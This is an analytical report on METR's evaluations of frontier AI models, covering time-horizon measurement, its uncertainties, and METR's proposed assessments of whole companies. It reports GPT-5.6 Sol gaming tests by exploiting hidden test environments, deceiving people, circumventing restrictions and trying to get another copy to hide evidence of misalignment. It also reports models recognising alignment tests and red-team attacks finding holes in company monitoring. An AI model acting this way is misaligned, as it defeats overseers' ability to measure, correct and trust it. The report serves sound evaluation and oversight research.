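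METR considers regular assessments of whole companies much more promising for risks from misalignment than reports on single models at their public release. Regular assessments are particularly useful for sabotage risk, because an internal agent's opportunities for sabotage depend on its permissions, which the company may change several times while the model is in use.

But METR's scale measures rogue deployments, and sabotage does not always need one. An agent that spoils an experiment during its assigned work is running with the company's full permission, so a search for unauthorised agents would not find it.

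## Whether measured task length can be compared with a requirement

METR's bound of more than 20 hours applies to real-world research and crime, but the time horizons it compared with that bound come from self-contained software problems that a program can score. The comparison is safe only if agents are no better at the work a threat involves than at those problems. METR had good reason to believe this in 2025, but by late 2026 it was true of only some kinds of work.

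### The developer trials

In METR's randomised trial of early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete their tasks when they could use AI. The result was consistent with METR's view that a benchmark score is a rough upper bound on real ability.

Part of the gap comes from how METR counts hours. On METR's own code, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If the same ratio holds for other projects, a task that counts as two hours on METR's scale may take only 7 to 24 minutes for someone who knows the project, as the developers in the trial did. Explaining such a task to an agent and checking the result can easily take longer than doing it.

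Automatic scoring is another reason measured task length may not be comparable with a requirement. METR found that agents performed substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it by algorithm. In March 2026, a METR study of SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real programming problems, found that maintainers would not merge many of the changes that pass its tests. The tests check whether code works, but maintainers also want it to be readable and to fit the rest of the project.

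METR's 2026 update on the trials reports that AI no longer slows developers down and that newer models speed them up materially, though METR could no longer measure by how much. Some developers declined to take part, or withheld certain tasks, because they expected AI to speed up that work. Many also ran agents on several tasks at once, which made the time spent on each one hard to interpret.

Suppose AI halves the time for half of all tasks and makes no difference to the rest, so it saves 25% overall. If developers withhold half of the tasks that AI would speed up, the measured saving is only 17%. METR likewise thinks the true acceleration was larger than its raw data showed.

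A pilot from November avoids some of these problems. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), every participant had eight hours of active working time to make the same script for fine-tuning a model run faster. METR randomly assigned each of them either Claude Opus 4.6 or Anthropic's newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody could choose which tasks to include, and time spent waiting for agents did not count. But the script's running time is very easy to measure, so the result may not carry over to research whose quality is hard to judge. The pilot also compares two AIs, whereas METR's tenfold criterion compares AI with no AI.

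### Work on which agents beat their score

In November 2025, METR knew of no case in which benchmarks like its own had significantly underestimated what agents could do in the areas it was concerned about. Such cases have since appeared in large software projects whose results are easy to verify. Redwood Research estimates that agents' time horizons on this kind of work are about 20 times as long as on METR's suite.

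Agents do well on these projects because they can easily correct their mistakes. An agent that can run thousands of tests on a program it is building can keep changing the code until they pass, so a job of several months becomes a long series of small repairs with immediate feedback. On some of METR's tasks, by contrast, the agent cannot see the tests used to score its work.

*AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines*, a summary of this argument, compares current agents to fast engineers with little taste, who can work for months once someone else has had the idea. It attributes the gap between such projects and METR's results mainly to the kind of task, and only partly to METR's elicitation. It also sorts some of the work of AI research by how easily an agent could check it:

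| Research task | Easy to verify? |
|---|---|
| Trying many training settings to find the best | Yes, because a metric decides |
| Small experiments | Yes, if the result can be verified |
| Tools that make training more efficient | Borderline, since they need some taste |
| Removing parts of a system to learn which ones matter | No, because the design takes judgement |

The factor of 20 is one researcher's estimate, and checking it by timing people on projects of this size would be extremely expensive. But even a much smaller factor would be a problem for an inability argument. If a threat required 200 hours of easily checked engineering, and agents' horizons on such work were five times their horizons on METR's suite, agents would meet the requirement once their METR horizon reached 40 hours. With a factor of 20, they would meet it at 10 hours.

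### Work on which they fall short of it

Figures from inside AI companies show a gap in the other direction. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI wrote that its automated research intern could do some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A second OpenAI post, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), covered where its agents' performance remained uneven.

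*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports some of the November results. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs trained models. A single time horizon would hide this difference between two kinds of work in the same company.

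If the success curve is as steep as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's, 46% success on tasks of that length means a 50% horizon of about 2.3 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that in METR's latest measurements OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If OpenAI's figures come from models of similar ability, horizons on METR's tasks are about 17 times longer than on the research tasks that OpenAI's staff hand over. Redwood's estimate is that horizons on easily checked programming tasks are about 20 times longer than on METR's suite. The two ratios involve different models and versions of the suite, but together they suggest that an agent's horizon can vary a few hundredfold within software and AI research.

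Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds an even larger gap at 80% reliability. Naam converted models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR horizons and compared them with internal data from OpenAI and Google. For the leading models of 1 September, the conversion gave 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). When Naam matched the models on both sides, the ratios fell to 33 and 41.

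Naam's critics objected that the index might be the wrong measure, that Anthropic might be far ahead of the two companies, and that some of the internal tasks might be impossible. The matched comparison partly answers the second objection. Impossible tasks could explain much of the remaining gap, because they affect an 80% horizon far more than a 50% horizon. Suppose 15% of the requests in a company are impossible. To succeed at 80% of all requests, an agent then has to complete 94% of the possible ones. On GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's curve, this makes the 80% horizon 5.4 times shorter and the 50% horizon only 1.5 times shorter. A 33-fold gap would shrink to about sixfold. That is still large, and a company that wants to automate research does have to cope with unclear and impossible requests.

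Evidence from another workplace also suggests that the gap is real. Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index. So a top benchmark score does not guarantee that a model can do such work as well as Epoch's staff.

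The usual explanation is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success and is easiest to apply where a program can check the answer. Epoch AI therefore warned that the acceleration it had found in mathematics and programming might not extend to tasks that are harder to verify.

Whether a METR score overstates or understates an agent's ability depends on the threat. Kwa and colleagues listed five systematic differences between their tasks and real ones, and Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes the list to criticize their work. In METR's tasks, a program does the scoring, no other agents take part, resources are rarely limited, a single mistake seldom ruins the attempt, and the environment hardly changes unless the agent acts on it. Rogue replication differs in all five ways. The AI would have to manage a budget while opponents responded to what it did, and one mistake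 could expose it. An agent's time horizon on software tasks is a plausible upper bound on its horizon for rogue replication. It is a much less reliable upper bound for the engineering in AI research, much of which consists of improving a numerical score.

### How the suite ran out of long tasks

METR can estimate an agent's 50% horizon only if its suite includes tasks that the agent usually completes and tasks that it usually fails. The hardest tasks in the current suite take people about 30 hours. In March 2026, METR corrected its estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's horizon to about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, it estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The suite cannot reliably measure horizons beyond 16 hours.

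A rough calculation shows why the upper limits are so high. On a curve as steep as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's, an agent with a 16-hour horizon would complete 37% of 30-hour tasks, and one with a 60-hour horizon would complete 64%. If the suite had ten such tasks, the expected scores would be 3.7 and 6.4. Chance commonly moves a score by one or two tasks, so METR could easily mistake one agent for the other. Running each task six times reduces this error less than one might expect, because an agent's runs at the same task usually all succeed or all fail.

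In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), Joel Becker of METR says that adding or removing one task might change the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. Becker was probably quoting the estimate from before 3 March, when METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected its measurements. David Rein, also of METR, wrote that the measurement really is "extremely noisy."

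METR had already tried to narrow these intervals by adding tasks to its suite in January. It reported that the new tasks lowered the top of Claude Opus 4.5's interval from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. For Opus 4.6, released the next month, the top was 5.5 times the estimate. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, going from the bottom of that interval to the top would take almost 16 months of progress.

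Planned Obsolescence did not take the 12 hours literally either. In January it had forecast a horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours. If METR's estimate was right, Mythos Preview had reached about 15 hours by May. The measurements could not fix the horizon to within a factor of two, but they were good enough to show that the forecast had been too low.

The obvious remedy is to use longer tasks, but they are expensive. Lee notes that METR pays at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on one 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Timing three people on each of 50 such tasks would cost $1.2 million before any bonuses. Experienced programmers might also have to leave their jobs to take part. Even with enough money, people would often disagree about whether a month-long project had succeeded.

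### The November 2026 capability update

METR currently responds by using longer tasks, without timing people on all of them, and by adding work that a program cannot score. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, gives the results for public models. In the rest of the title, the researchers warn that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

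The exponential trend in task length has continued on tasks with checkable answers. Faisal gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, somewhat shorter than the 131 days (about 4.3 months) METR found in January. Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than any in the original suite, but METR estimated those durations rather than measuring them. A horizon of a working week therefore depends more on researchers' estimates than the two-hour horizons of 2025 did.

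The open-ended tasks come closer to what METR thinks automated research would require. In one, models design a new AI evaluation and METR's researchers judge it. In another, models score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Yet according to the same summary, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless an evaluation can clear METR's bar without being useful to METR.

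Either way, models have improved at this kind of judgement from a low level, but nobody can yet say how fast. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish. With so few grades, an evaluator can report that models are near the bar today but cannot reliably predict when they will be well above it. This is a serious limitation for risk reports, which have to cover the tested model's successors too.

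The grades have one advantage over hours. Evaluation design is itself part of AI research, so judging whether AI can do it doesn't require guessing how a software score would transfer. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the change and thought much more work of this kind was necessary.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheats

For METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version and access to the model's raw reasoning. Sol cheated unusually often, a problem that longer tasks would not have fixed. METR defines cheating as raising a score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or by using a method that the task forbids. On one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

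METR then had to decide how to count those runs:

| Runs with cheating count as | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five working years. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, so there was almost nothing to limit how high the estimate could go.

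None of the three methods measures what Sol could have done without cheating. Counting a cheating run as a failure underestimates the agent's ability if it could have solved the task honestly, which it might have. Counting the run as a success credits the agent with software it never wrote. Discarding such runs makes the agent look more capable than it is, because an agent has more reason to cheat when it is stuck, so this tends to leave out tasks it couldn't solve. METR could narrow the range by closing the loopholes and repeating those tasks. It thinks its prompts and the wording of its instructions can affect how often models cheat.

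For rogue replication and sabotage, the cheating is also evidence of a relevant skill. Finding a weakness in a test environment and using it to obtain hidden information is more like evading a company's controls than writing the requested program is. METR's standard method records such a run as a failure. That is right for measuring software engineering, but an evaluator who looks only at the resulting time horizon will miss what the agent was able to do.

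METR trusted none of these figures and relied instead on OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend. It concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. Both conclusions are plausible, since other companies were using models of similar strength without fully automating their research. But the benchmark scores came from the developer, and a long-term trend is weak evidence about whether a new model has departed from it.

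METR focused on capability because it thought Sol's limited capability did more than its alignment to reduce the risk of catastrophic loss of control. It also drew some reassurance from the fact that OpenAI had caught and shared incidents in which Sol deceived people or circumvented restrictions, including attempts to have another copy conceal evidence of misalignment. METR reasoned that OpenAI would probably also notice something worse, such as systematic power-seeking. If future models showed much less misbehaviour, METR might become more concerned, because the models might have learned to hide it.

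### Human times and curves

A time horizon also depends on how long humans took to do the tasks and on the curve that METR fits to the results. Witkin considers the human times so poor that the whole measure is worthless. METR recruited its workers mainly through its staff's professional network and had about three successful attempts per task. It paid by the hour, so anyone who did not expect to win the bonus for the fastest time could earn more by working slowly. In a sample of 50 recordings, people doing short tasks spent a quarter or more of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit. Witkin also estimates that almost two-thirds of the HCAST tasks in the original suite were at some risk of contamination, because the tasks or their solutions were public and models might have seen them in training.

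These criticisms are mostly sound, but they matter less for an argument that a model lacks a capability than for a forecast of mass unemployment. Slow workers and memorised solutions both make agents look more capable than they are. An evaluator who wants to show that a model falls below a requirement can tolerate errors in that direction.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found an error in the other direction. METR averages only people's successful attempts. If one person finishes a task in four hours and two others give up after eight, METR records four hours, although the task is evidently harder than that. Accounting for failed attempts raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

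The table compares the effects of several choices on the 50% horizon:

| Choice | Effect |
|---|---|
| Fitting other reasonable curves (METR, March 2026) | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Leaving out publicly available tasks (METR, March 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to about 7 |
| Taking failed human attempts into account (ErnestScribbler) | 28% to 47% higher |
| A systematic error in human times as large as the spread between people (ErnestScribbler) | 2.3 times higher or lower |
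| Counting cheating as success (METR, June 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol rises from 11.3 hours to more than 270 |

Readers of Witkin's article replied that the trend matters more than the exact hours. If every human time were overstated by a factor of two, every horizon would be too, and the doubling time would not change. ErnestScribbler's results support this reply, since the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

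The reply fails if the error grows with task length. Witkin argues that it does, because expertise saves more time on long tasks than on short ones. Suppose experts would need half the recorded time for a one-hour task but only a quarter of it for a 16-hour task. Measured progress from one hour to 16 hours would then really be progress from half an hour to four hours, which is three doublings instead of four. A measured doubling time of 131 days would become about 175 days. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short, and real progress would be faster than it looks. Testing this requires data that METR has not published, and ErnestScribbler has asked for it.

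*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) questions another assumption, that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian fitted a flexible curve to the results of 26 AIs on METR's 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose at a nearly steady rate outside that range. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The 80% horizons of late 2025 are particularly sensitive to small differences in ability, which can change a horizon a great deal where the curve is flat. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 80% horizon was about 30 minutes, at the edge of the flat stretch. The 50% horizons of recent models lie well above it.

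Lewis (2026) goes further in *General capability* and argues that no existing measure of AI has equal steps, as degrees Celsius do. An inability argument can still hold if it claims only that the model is below the requirement, because that claim needs only a ranking. Claims about how far below the model is, or how soon a successor will reach the requirement, need a scale with equal steps.

Even a perfect trend would not make it safe to compare the measured horizon with a requirement. A forecaster can tolerate a 2.3-fold error in all the human times, because at 131 days per doubling it shifts a predicted date by about five months. But an evaluator has to compare today's horizon with a requirement that may come from a different source, such as Lifland's six months of real work. An error in METR's human times would change the horizon without changing that requirement.

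## How far the verdicts depend on the requirement

An error in a model's time horizon, or in the requirement it is compared with, matters most when the two are close. They were far apart in November 2025, when METR measured GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 2.7 hours and argued that research automation and rogue replication both required more than 20 hours. How long that gap would last depended on the exact requirement, the pace of progress and the uncertainty in the measurement. METR does not vary these assumptions one by one in its reports, so the sensitivity tables in this section were calculated for this report.

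### Months until a model meets the requirement

If a model's horizon is h hours and its successors' horizons double every D months, they reach a requirement of C hours after

months = D × log2(C/h)

Going from 2.7 hours to 20 hours takes 2.89 doublings, or about 20 months if each doubling takes seven months. The table gives the wait from November 2025 for three requirements: half a working week, a full working week and a working month (a twelfth of a 2,000-hour working year).

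| Requirement at 50% reliability | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 105 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 20 months | 12 months | 10 months |
| 40 hours | 27 months | 16 months | 13 months |
| 167 hours | 42 months | 24 months | 21 months |

METR originally estimated the doubling time at seven months, and later at four months for more recent models. It found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fell between the two trends. The 105-day figure comes from *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 post that takes a value midway between METR's trends for 2024–2025 and for 2025 alone.

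Because growth is exponential, a large change in the requirement changes the wait only modestly. Halving the requirement shortens the wait by one doubling time, whatever the starting point. Raising it from half a week to a month, a factor of more than eight, adds 21 months at the slowest growth rate and 11 at the fastest.

Estimates of the pace differ. On its enlarged task suite, METR found a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024, compared with 131 days for those released since 2023. Epoch AI estimated that growth in METR's horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024, which would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months. Horizons would reach 20 hours in 8 months if they doubled every 89 days, and in 14 months if they doubled every five months.

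*METR Time Horizons* expected the fast pace to be temporary, because companies were rapidly increasing the computing power they spent on reinforcement learning and could not keep doing so once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of their total computing power. If horizons doubled every 105 days for a year and every seven months after that, they would take 29 months to reach 167 hours instead of 21. METR's results from November 2026 show no slowdown on tasks with checkable answers.

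A requirement also needs a stated reliability. METR expected an agent's 80% horizon to be about a quarter of its 50% horizon, so 20 hours at 80% reliability corresponds to 80 hours at 50%. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% therefore adds two doublings, or between 7 and 14 months. But the ratio varies a great deal between models. The Decoder reported an 80% horizon of 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, whose 50% horizon was nearly five hours. With that ratio, requiring 80% reliability adds 3.4 doublings.

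The uncertainty in METR's measurement matters just as much. OpenAI would reach 20 hours in about six months if it started at the upper limit of the confidence interval, 5.8 hours, and followed the fastest trend, but would need 28 months if it started at the lower limit, 75 minutes, and followed the slowest.

METR's verdict covered only the following six months, so it holds for any requirement above the horizon that OpenAI's models would reach in that time. The next table shows this horizon.

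| Horizon in November 2025 | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 105 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 hours (central estimate) | 4.9 hours | 7.6 hours | 9.0 hours |
| 5.8 hours (upper limit) | 10.6 hours | 16.5 hours | 19.5 hours |

Starting from the central estimate, METR could have halved its requirement from 20 hours to 10 and reached the same verdict at any of the three paces. The projection comes close to 20 hours only if it starts from the upper limit and uses the fastest pace. Adding METR's 60-day allowance for unreleased models would raise that projection to 29 hours.

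METR's own worst case for April 2026, 13 hours 25 minutes, is lower because METR did not use the worst case for every assumption. Starting at the upper limit, applying the 60-day allowance and doubling every five to six months gives the same figure.

### The projection a year later

OpenAI's next models, GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026), both scored about six and a half hours in METR's measurements. That is about 65% more than the 3 hours 57 minutes that November's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scores on the same task suite, which corresponds to a doubling every three and a half to four months. The increase looks like 2.4-fold in less than three months if the new scores are compared with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's original 2 hours 42 minutes, which METR measured before it enlarged the suite in January.

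If the worst case rises by the same factor as the November model's score, it becomes about 19 hours 40 minutes. OpenAI's February model scored a third of that, so the projection held for the models METR had measured by then. New tasks alone would have moved METR's worst case almost to its 20-hour ceiling, so a bound in hours depends heavily on the task suite.

OpenAI's 80% horizons rose only from 41 minutes to 47 over the same months. If an evaluator had stated the requirement at 80% reliability, the margin would have shrunk very little by February, whereas at 50% it would have shrunk substantially. Part of the difference may be noise from failures on short tasks.

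Other companies moved faster. Claude Opus 4.6 had already come close to METR's worst case in February, with a time horizon of 12 hours, and METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more that spring. Both figures come from METR's new task suite, which raised the estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 by 11% and GPT-5 by 55%. Reversing increases of that size turns the 12 hours into 8 to 11 on the old suite, and the 16 into 10 to 14. METR's projection for OpenAI would therefore have been too optimistic as a guide to the whole industry.

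One of OpenAI's own models passed 20 hours within the year. Faisal's account of METR's November 2026 measurements puts GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, or 40 hours. Going from 3 hours 57 minutes to 40 hours in twelve months takes 3.3 doublings, or one every 3.6 months. The comparison is rough because METR had by then added even longer tasks, many with estimated human completion times. Even so, a doubling time of 105 days has been a much better guide than one of seven months.

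### When the scoring rule decided the result

METR's conclusions in 2025 did not depend on the exact requirement, but they would have if METR had repeated the same argument for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The table shows how long OpenAI would have needed to reach each requirement under METR's three ways of counting runs in which Sol cheated. The low end of each range is based on a doubling time of 105 days, and the high end on one of seven months.

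| Cheating counts as | 20 hours | 40 hours | 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure (11.3 hours) | 3 to 6 months | 6 to 13 months | 13 to 27 months |
| Missing data (71 hours) | Already passed | Already passed | 4 to 9 months |
| Success (more than 270 hours) | Already passed | Already passed | Already passed |

Under METR's standard scoring, Sol was less than one doubling short of 20 hours. Even at seven months per doubling, its successors would have reached 20 hours in just under six months, so the November argument could not have supported another six-month verdict. The argument would no longer have given a reason to think the successors were safe, though that would not have shown they were dangerous.

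The scoring rule could change Sol's horizon by more than four and a half doublings, while raising the requirement from half a week to a month changes the gap between the horizon and the requirement by only three. Evaluators who agreed exactly on what research automation requires could therefore still have disagreed about whether Sol met that requirement.

For Claude Mythos 5, also in June, the calculation is impossible because METR had no upper limit for h. METR said it would need to develop additional hard tasks to find an upper limit by testing alone.

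Errors in the requirement can be large too. *METR Time Horizons* guessed that models with horizons of six months, or about 1,000 hours, would probably be enough to roughly double the speed of AI companies' internal research. In November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably already improving its models at twice the old rate, when the longest reported horizon was about a working week, or 40 hours. Research speed and the rate of model improvement are different measures, and Anthropic may have had stronger models internally. But if the guess was 25 times too high, it would have put the acceleration 16 months too late, assuming horizons double every 105 days. The widest gap METR relied on in 2025, between GPT-5's horizon and 20 hours, was only a factor of nine.

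### What can replace the margin

*Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk* calls inability the simplest of three types of safety argument, and says it becomes harder to sustain as models improve. If a model's capabilities are not clearly below the requirement, an evaluator has to show that a capable model will not cause a catastrophe, or that other people and systems would stop it.

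The absence of observed harm is weak evidence that rare catastrophes are unlikely, though METR has sometimes drawn reassurance from it, as it did with Claude Opus 4.6. If no catastrophe occurs in T months, and the underlying rate is constant, one can rule out with 95% confidence only rates above 3/T a month. METR published its evaluations of Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 in June, September and November, so each model had about two or three months before its successor. Three months without a catastrophe would rule out only rates above one a month, which is higher than anyone expected.

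Smaller incidents are more frequent and more informative, and those in 2026 have not been reassuring. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that, after a wave of misalignment incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety.

Evidence about alignment could support a verdict even for a very capable model, but alignment tests are becoming less informative. For a note that METR published on 16 November, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor had AI agents investigate 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap. A model that recognises an alignment test may behave well on it but differently when doing real work.

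Records of real incidents avoid that problem, but training could teach models to hide their misbehaviour, a concern METR had about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR thought evaluators could not check for this in a traditional pre-release evaluation, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

Some verdicts rely on comparison with an earlier model. Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 argues that the model showed no new concerning alignment properties and was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had rated as posing very low alignment risk. Such a comparison is sensible for a minor upgrade and doesn't need a requirement stated in hours, but any mistake in the earlier rating carries over to the new one. Three weeks later, Anthropic raised its general rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low.

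Safeguards are easier to test. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. By October, according to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring, with similar results. These findings let the companies fix particular weaknesses, but suggest that a capable agent could have found some of them.

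An argument from safeguards still contains a capability requirement, which is the skill needed to get past them. This requirement has an advantage over "more than 20 hours" because people can attack the real system and see what works. But the results of those attacks go out of date whenever the company changes its monitoring or trains a model that is better at evading it.

For research automation, an evaluator can also measure the acceleration directly instead of guessing which time horizon would produce it. The disadvantage is that an acceleration takes months to detect. Suppose a company's best score on a capability index normally rises by 15 points a year and the pace doubles. After three months the extra gain is less than four points. By comparison, Epoch AI's margin of error for a single model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, ran from about 2.5 points below the estimate to 4.4 above it. The company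 would probably need at least six months of results to be reasonably sure of a doubling, and by then it would have made a year's worth of progress at the old pace.

### METR's proposal for assessing companies

In October 2026 METR proposed assessing the use of AI inside companies, with three separate questions. METR wants evidence on all three to reach the public:

- **Alignment:** what a developer's internal incidents reveal, and whether its training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment.
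- **Control:** whether internal agents could get away with serious harm without anyone catching them.
- **Acceleration:** how much AI automation is speeding up the growth of capabilities inside the company.

None of the three requires a time horizon. The question about alignment addresses METR's worry about Sol, because it covers how training affects the evidence as well as what the evidence contains. A finding that incidents had become rarer would be reassuring only if the company had not trained its models to hide them.

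Asking separate questions also prevents a good answer to one from hiding a bad answer to another. For example, a company could have reliable monitoring and still be accelerating dangerously. But METR would still have to combine the answers into an overall judgement of risk. If alignment and control both looked doubtful, the verdict would again depend on what the agents could do.

METR's recent evaluations of single models show what this kind of access would add. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on background trends and on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR ran only a few tests of its own, to supplement this evidence. An evaluator who works this way can notice when a developer's account does not fit the trend, but is unlikely to find anything the developer has missed.

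In its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, METR (2026) asked whether using the model now would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already dramatically accelerated it while Anthropic was developing the model. The second question was not in the 2025 reports. It can't be answered by testing the finished model, because the answer depends on how the company worked in the preceding months.

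METR had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and used five tasks. One was a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Another tested how well Opus 5.5 could judge conceptual arguments. METR did not try to verify whether Anthropic was complying with any threshold in its policies, and it did not assess the model's alignment. METR drafted the summary and approved the final text after Anthropic had a chance to review and edit it.

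In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, Anthropic concluded that the model was far from being able to substitute for the company's researchers and engineers, and that internal measures did not show "a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in the pace of development. It added that external testing was consistent with this.

Six weeks later, METR estimated that the pace had probably doubled, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. The two statements are easier to reconcile than they look, because on METR's figures AI alone would have raised the pace by a factor of 1.8, and would double it only when the total reached a factor of 2.25. The threshold in Anthropic's policy, however, is that progress has doubled, plausibly in large part because of AI, which is an easier condition to meet. A reader of the system card could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic was further from its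 threshold than it was.

METR examined an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with both kinds of access. METR (2026) first tested it through ordinary API access, with some information from Anthropic. On 23 September, METR judged the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It was uncertain whether the model could fully automate AI research but thought it unlikely. The same version appears in METR's assessment of Anthropic as "Model 3 Early". When METR published its September observations in November, it referred readers to that assessment for its broader understanding of research automation at the company, because by then it had seen much more internal information.

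Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) goes further than METR's proposal by calling for outside evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees. Apollo, which also evaluates AI systems for developers, argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo has been taking steps to become such an evaluator, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its point about timing is sound. Evaluators would also need to be able to tell others what they found.

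### Evidence that outsiders can check

Cotra thinks the current emphasis on "verifying" companies' safety claims is premature, because most of the claims are too vague to confirm or refute and no company's public claims cover every important question about loss of control. Evaluators should therefore produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can form their own views without trusting the evaluators' judgement.

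She gives three reasons. Companies could learn one another's safety methods in enough detail to copy them, which is legally and socially difficult to arrange in private. Outside scientists, who have less to gain from rapid progress, could help set standards. The public could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to choose a lenient one.

The third reason applies directly to capability requirements. An evaluator who writes only that a model is "unlikely" to automate research may have used a demanding requirement or an easy one, and readers can't tell which. If the evaluator publishes the measurements and the reasoning, readers can substitute their own requirement, as in the tables above for November 2025.

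Findings about acceleration are harder to publish than findings about monitoring or alignment. An account of how AI speeds up one company's research could help its competitors go faster, whereas every company could become safer by learning how another catches misbehaving agents. Anthropic gave the risk of helping competitors as its reason for redacting parts of METR's assessment. Globaia's summary of that assessment says METR admitted that the public has to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal. It also says METR changed its view of the bottlenecks to further progress several times during the work, and readers cannot tell whether the last change was an improvement.

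Cotra, who stresses that she is not speaking for her employer, accepts that evaluators can't publish everything. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, which she presents as a good attempt at transparency, includes an appendix on methods but not the prompts or the code. Her standard is still useful for acceleration, because an evaluator could publish intermediate results, such as a range for researchers' uplift, without revealing the techniques behind it, though a company might not allow even that.

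### Fixed thresholds and case-by-case judgement

A fixed threshold is useful because people can check it later. METR wrote in November 2025 that the threats it studied required a time horizon of more than 20 hours, and within a year measured horizons had passed that figure. If METR had written only that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max seemed safe, nobody could have said when its reasoning stopped applying.

A threshold's weakness is that the measure can change while the number stays the same. The new suite raised GPT-5's result by an amount that would normally take more than two months of real progress, at a doubling time of 105 days. A company with a 20-hour threshold could have crossed it by accepting the new suite, or delayed crossing it by keeping the old one. Thresholds based on acceleration have a similar problem, as shown by the two wordings of Anthropic's factor-of-two threshold.

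Case-by-case judgement can take such changes into account, along with incidents and kinds of work that no benchmark covers. But the question can shift from one case to the next:

| Model and date of METR's judgement | What METR thought unlikely or did not expect | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | A speed-up of researchers of more than ten times, or rogue replication, within six months | Projected time horizon |
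| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Full and reliable automation of frontier projects lasting several weeks | Hard tasks, the trend and some information from Anthropic |
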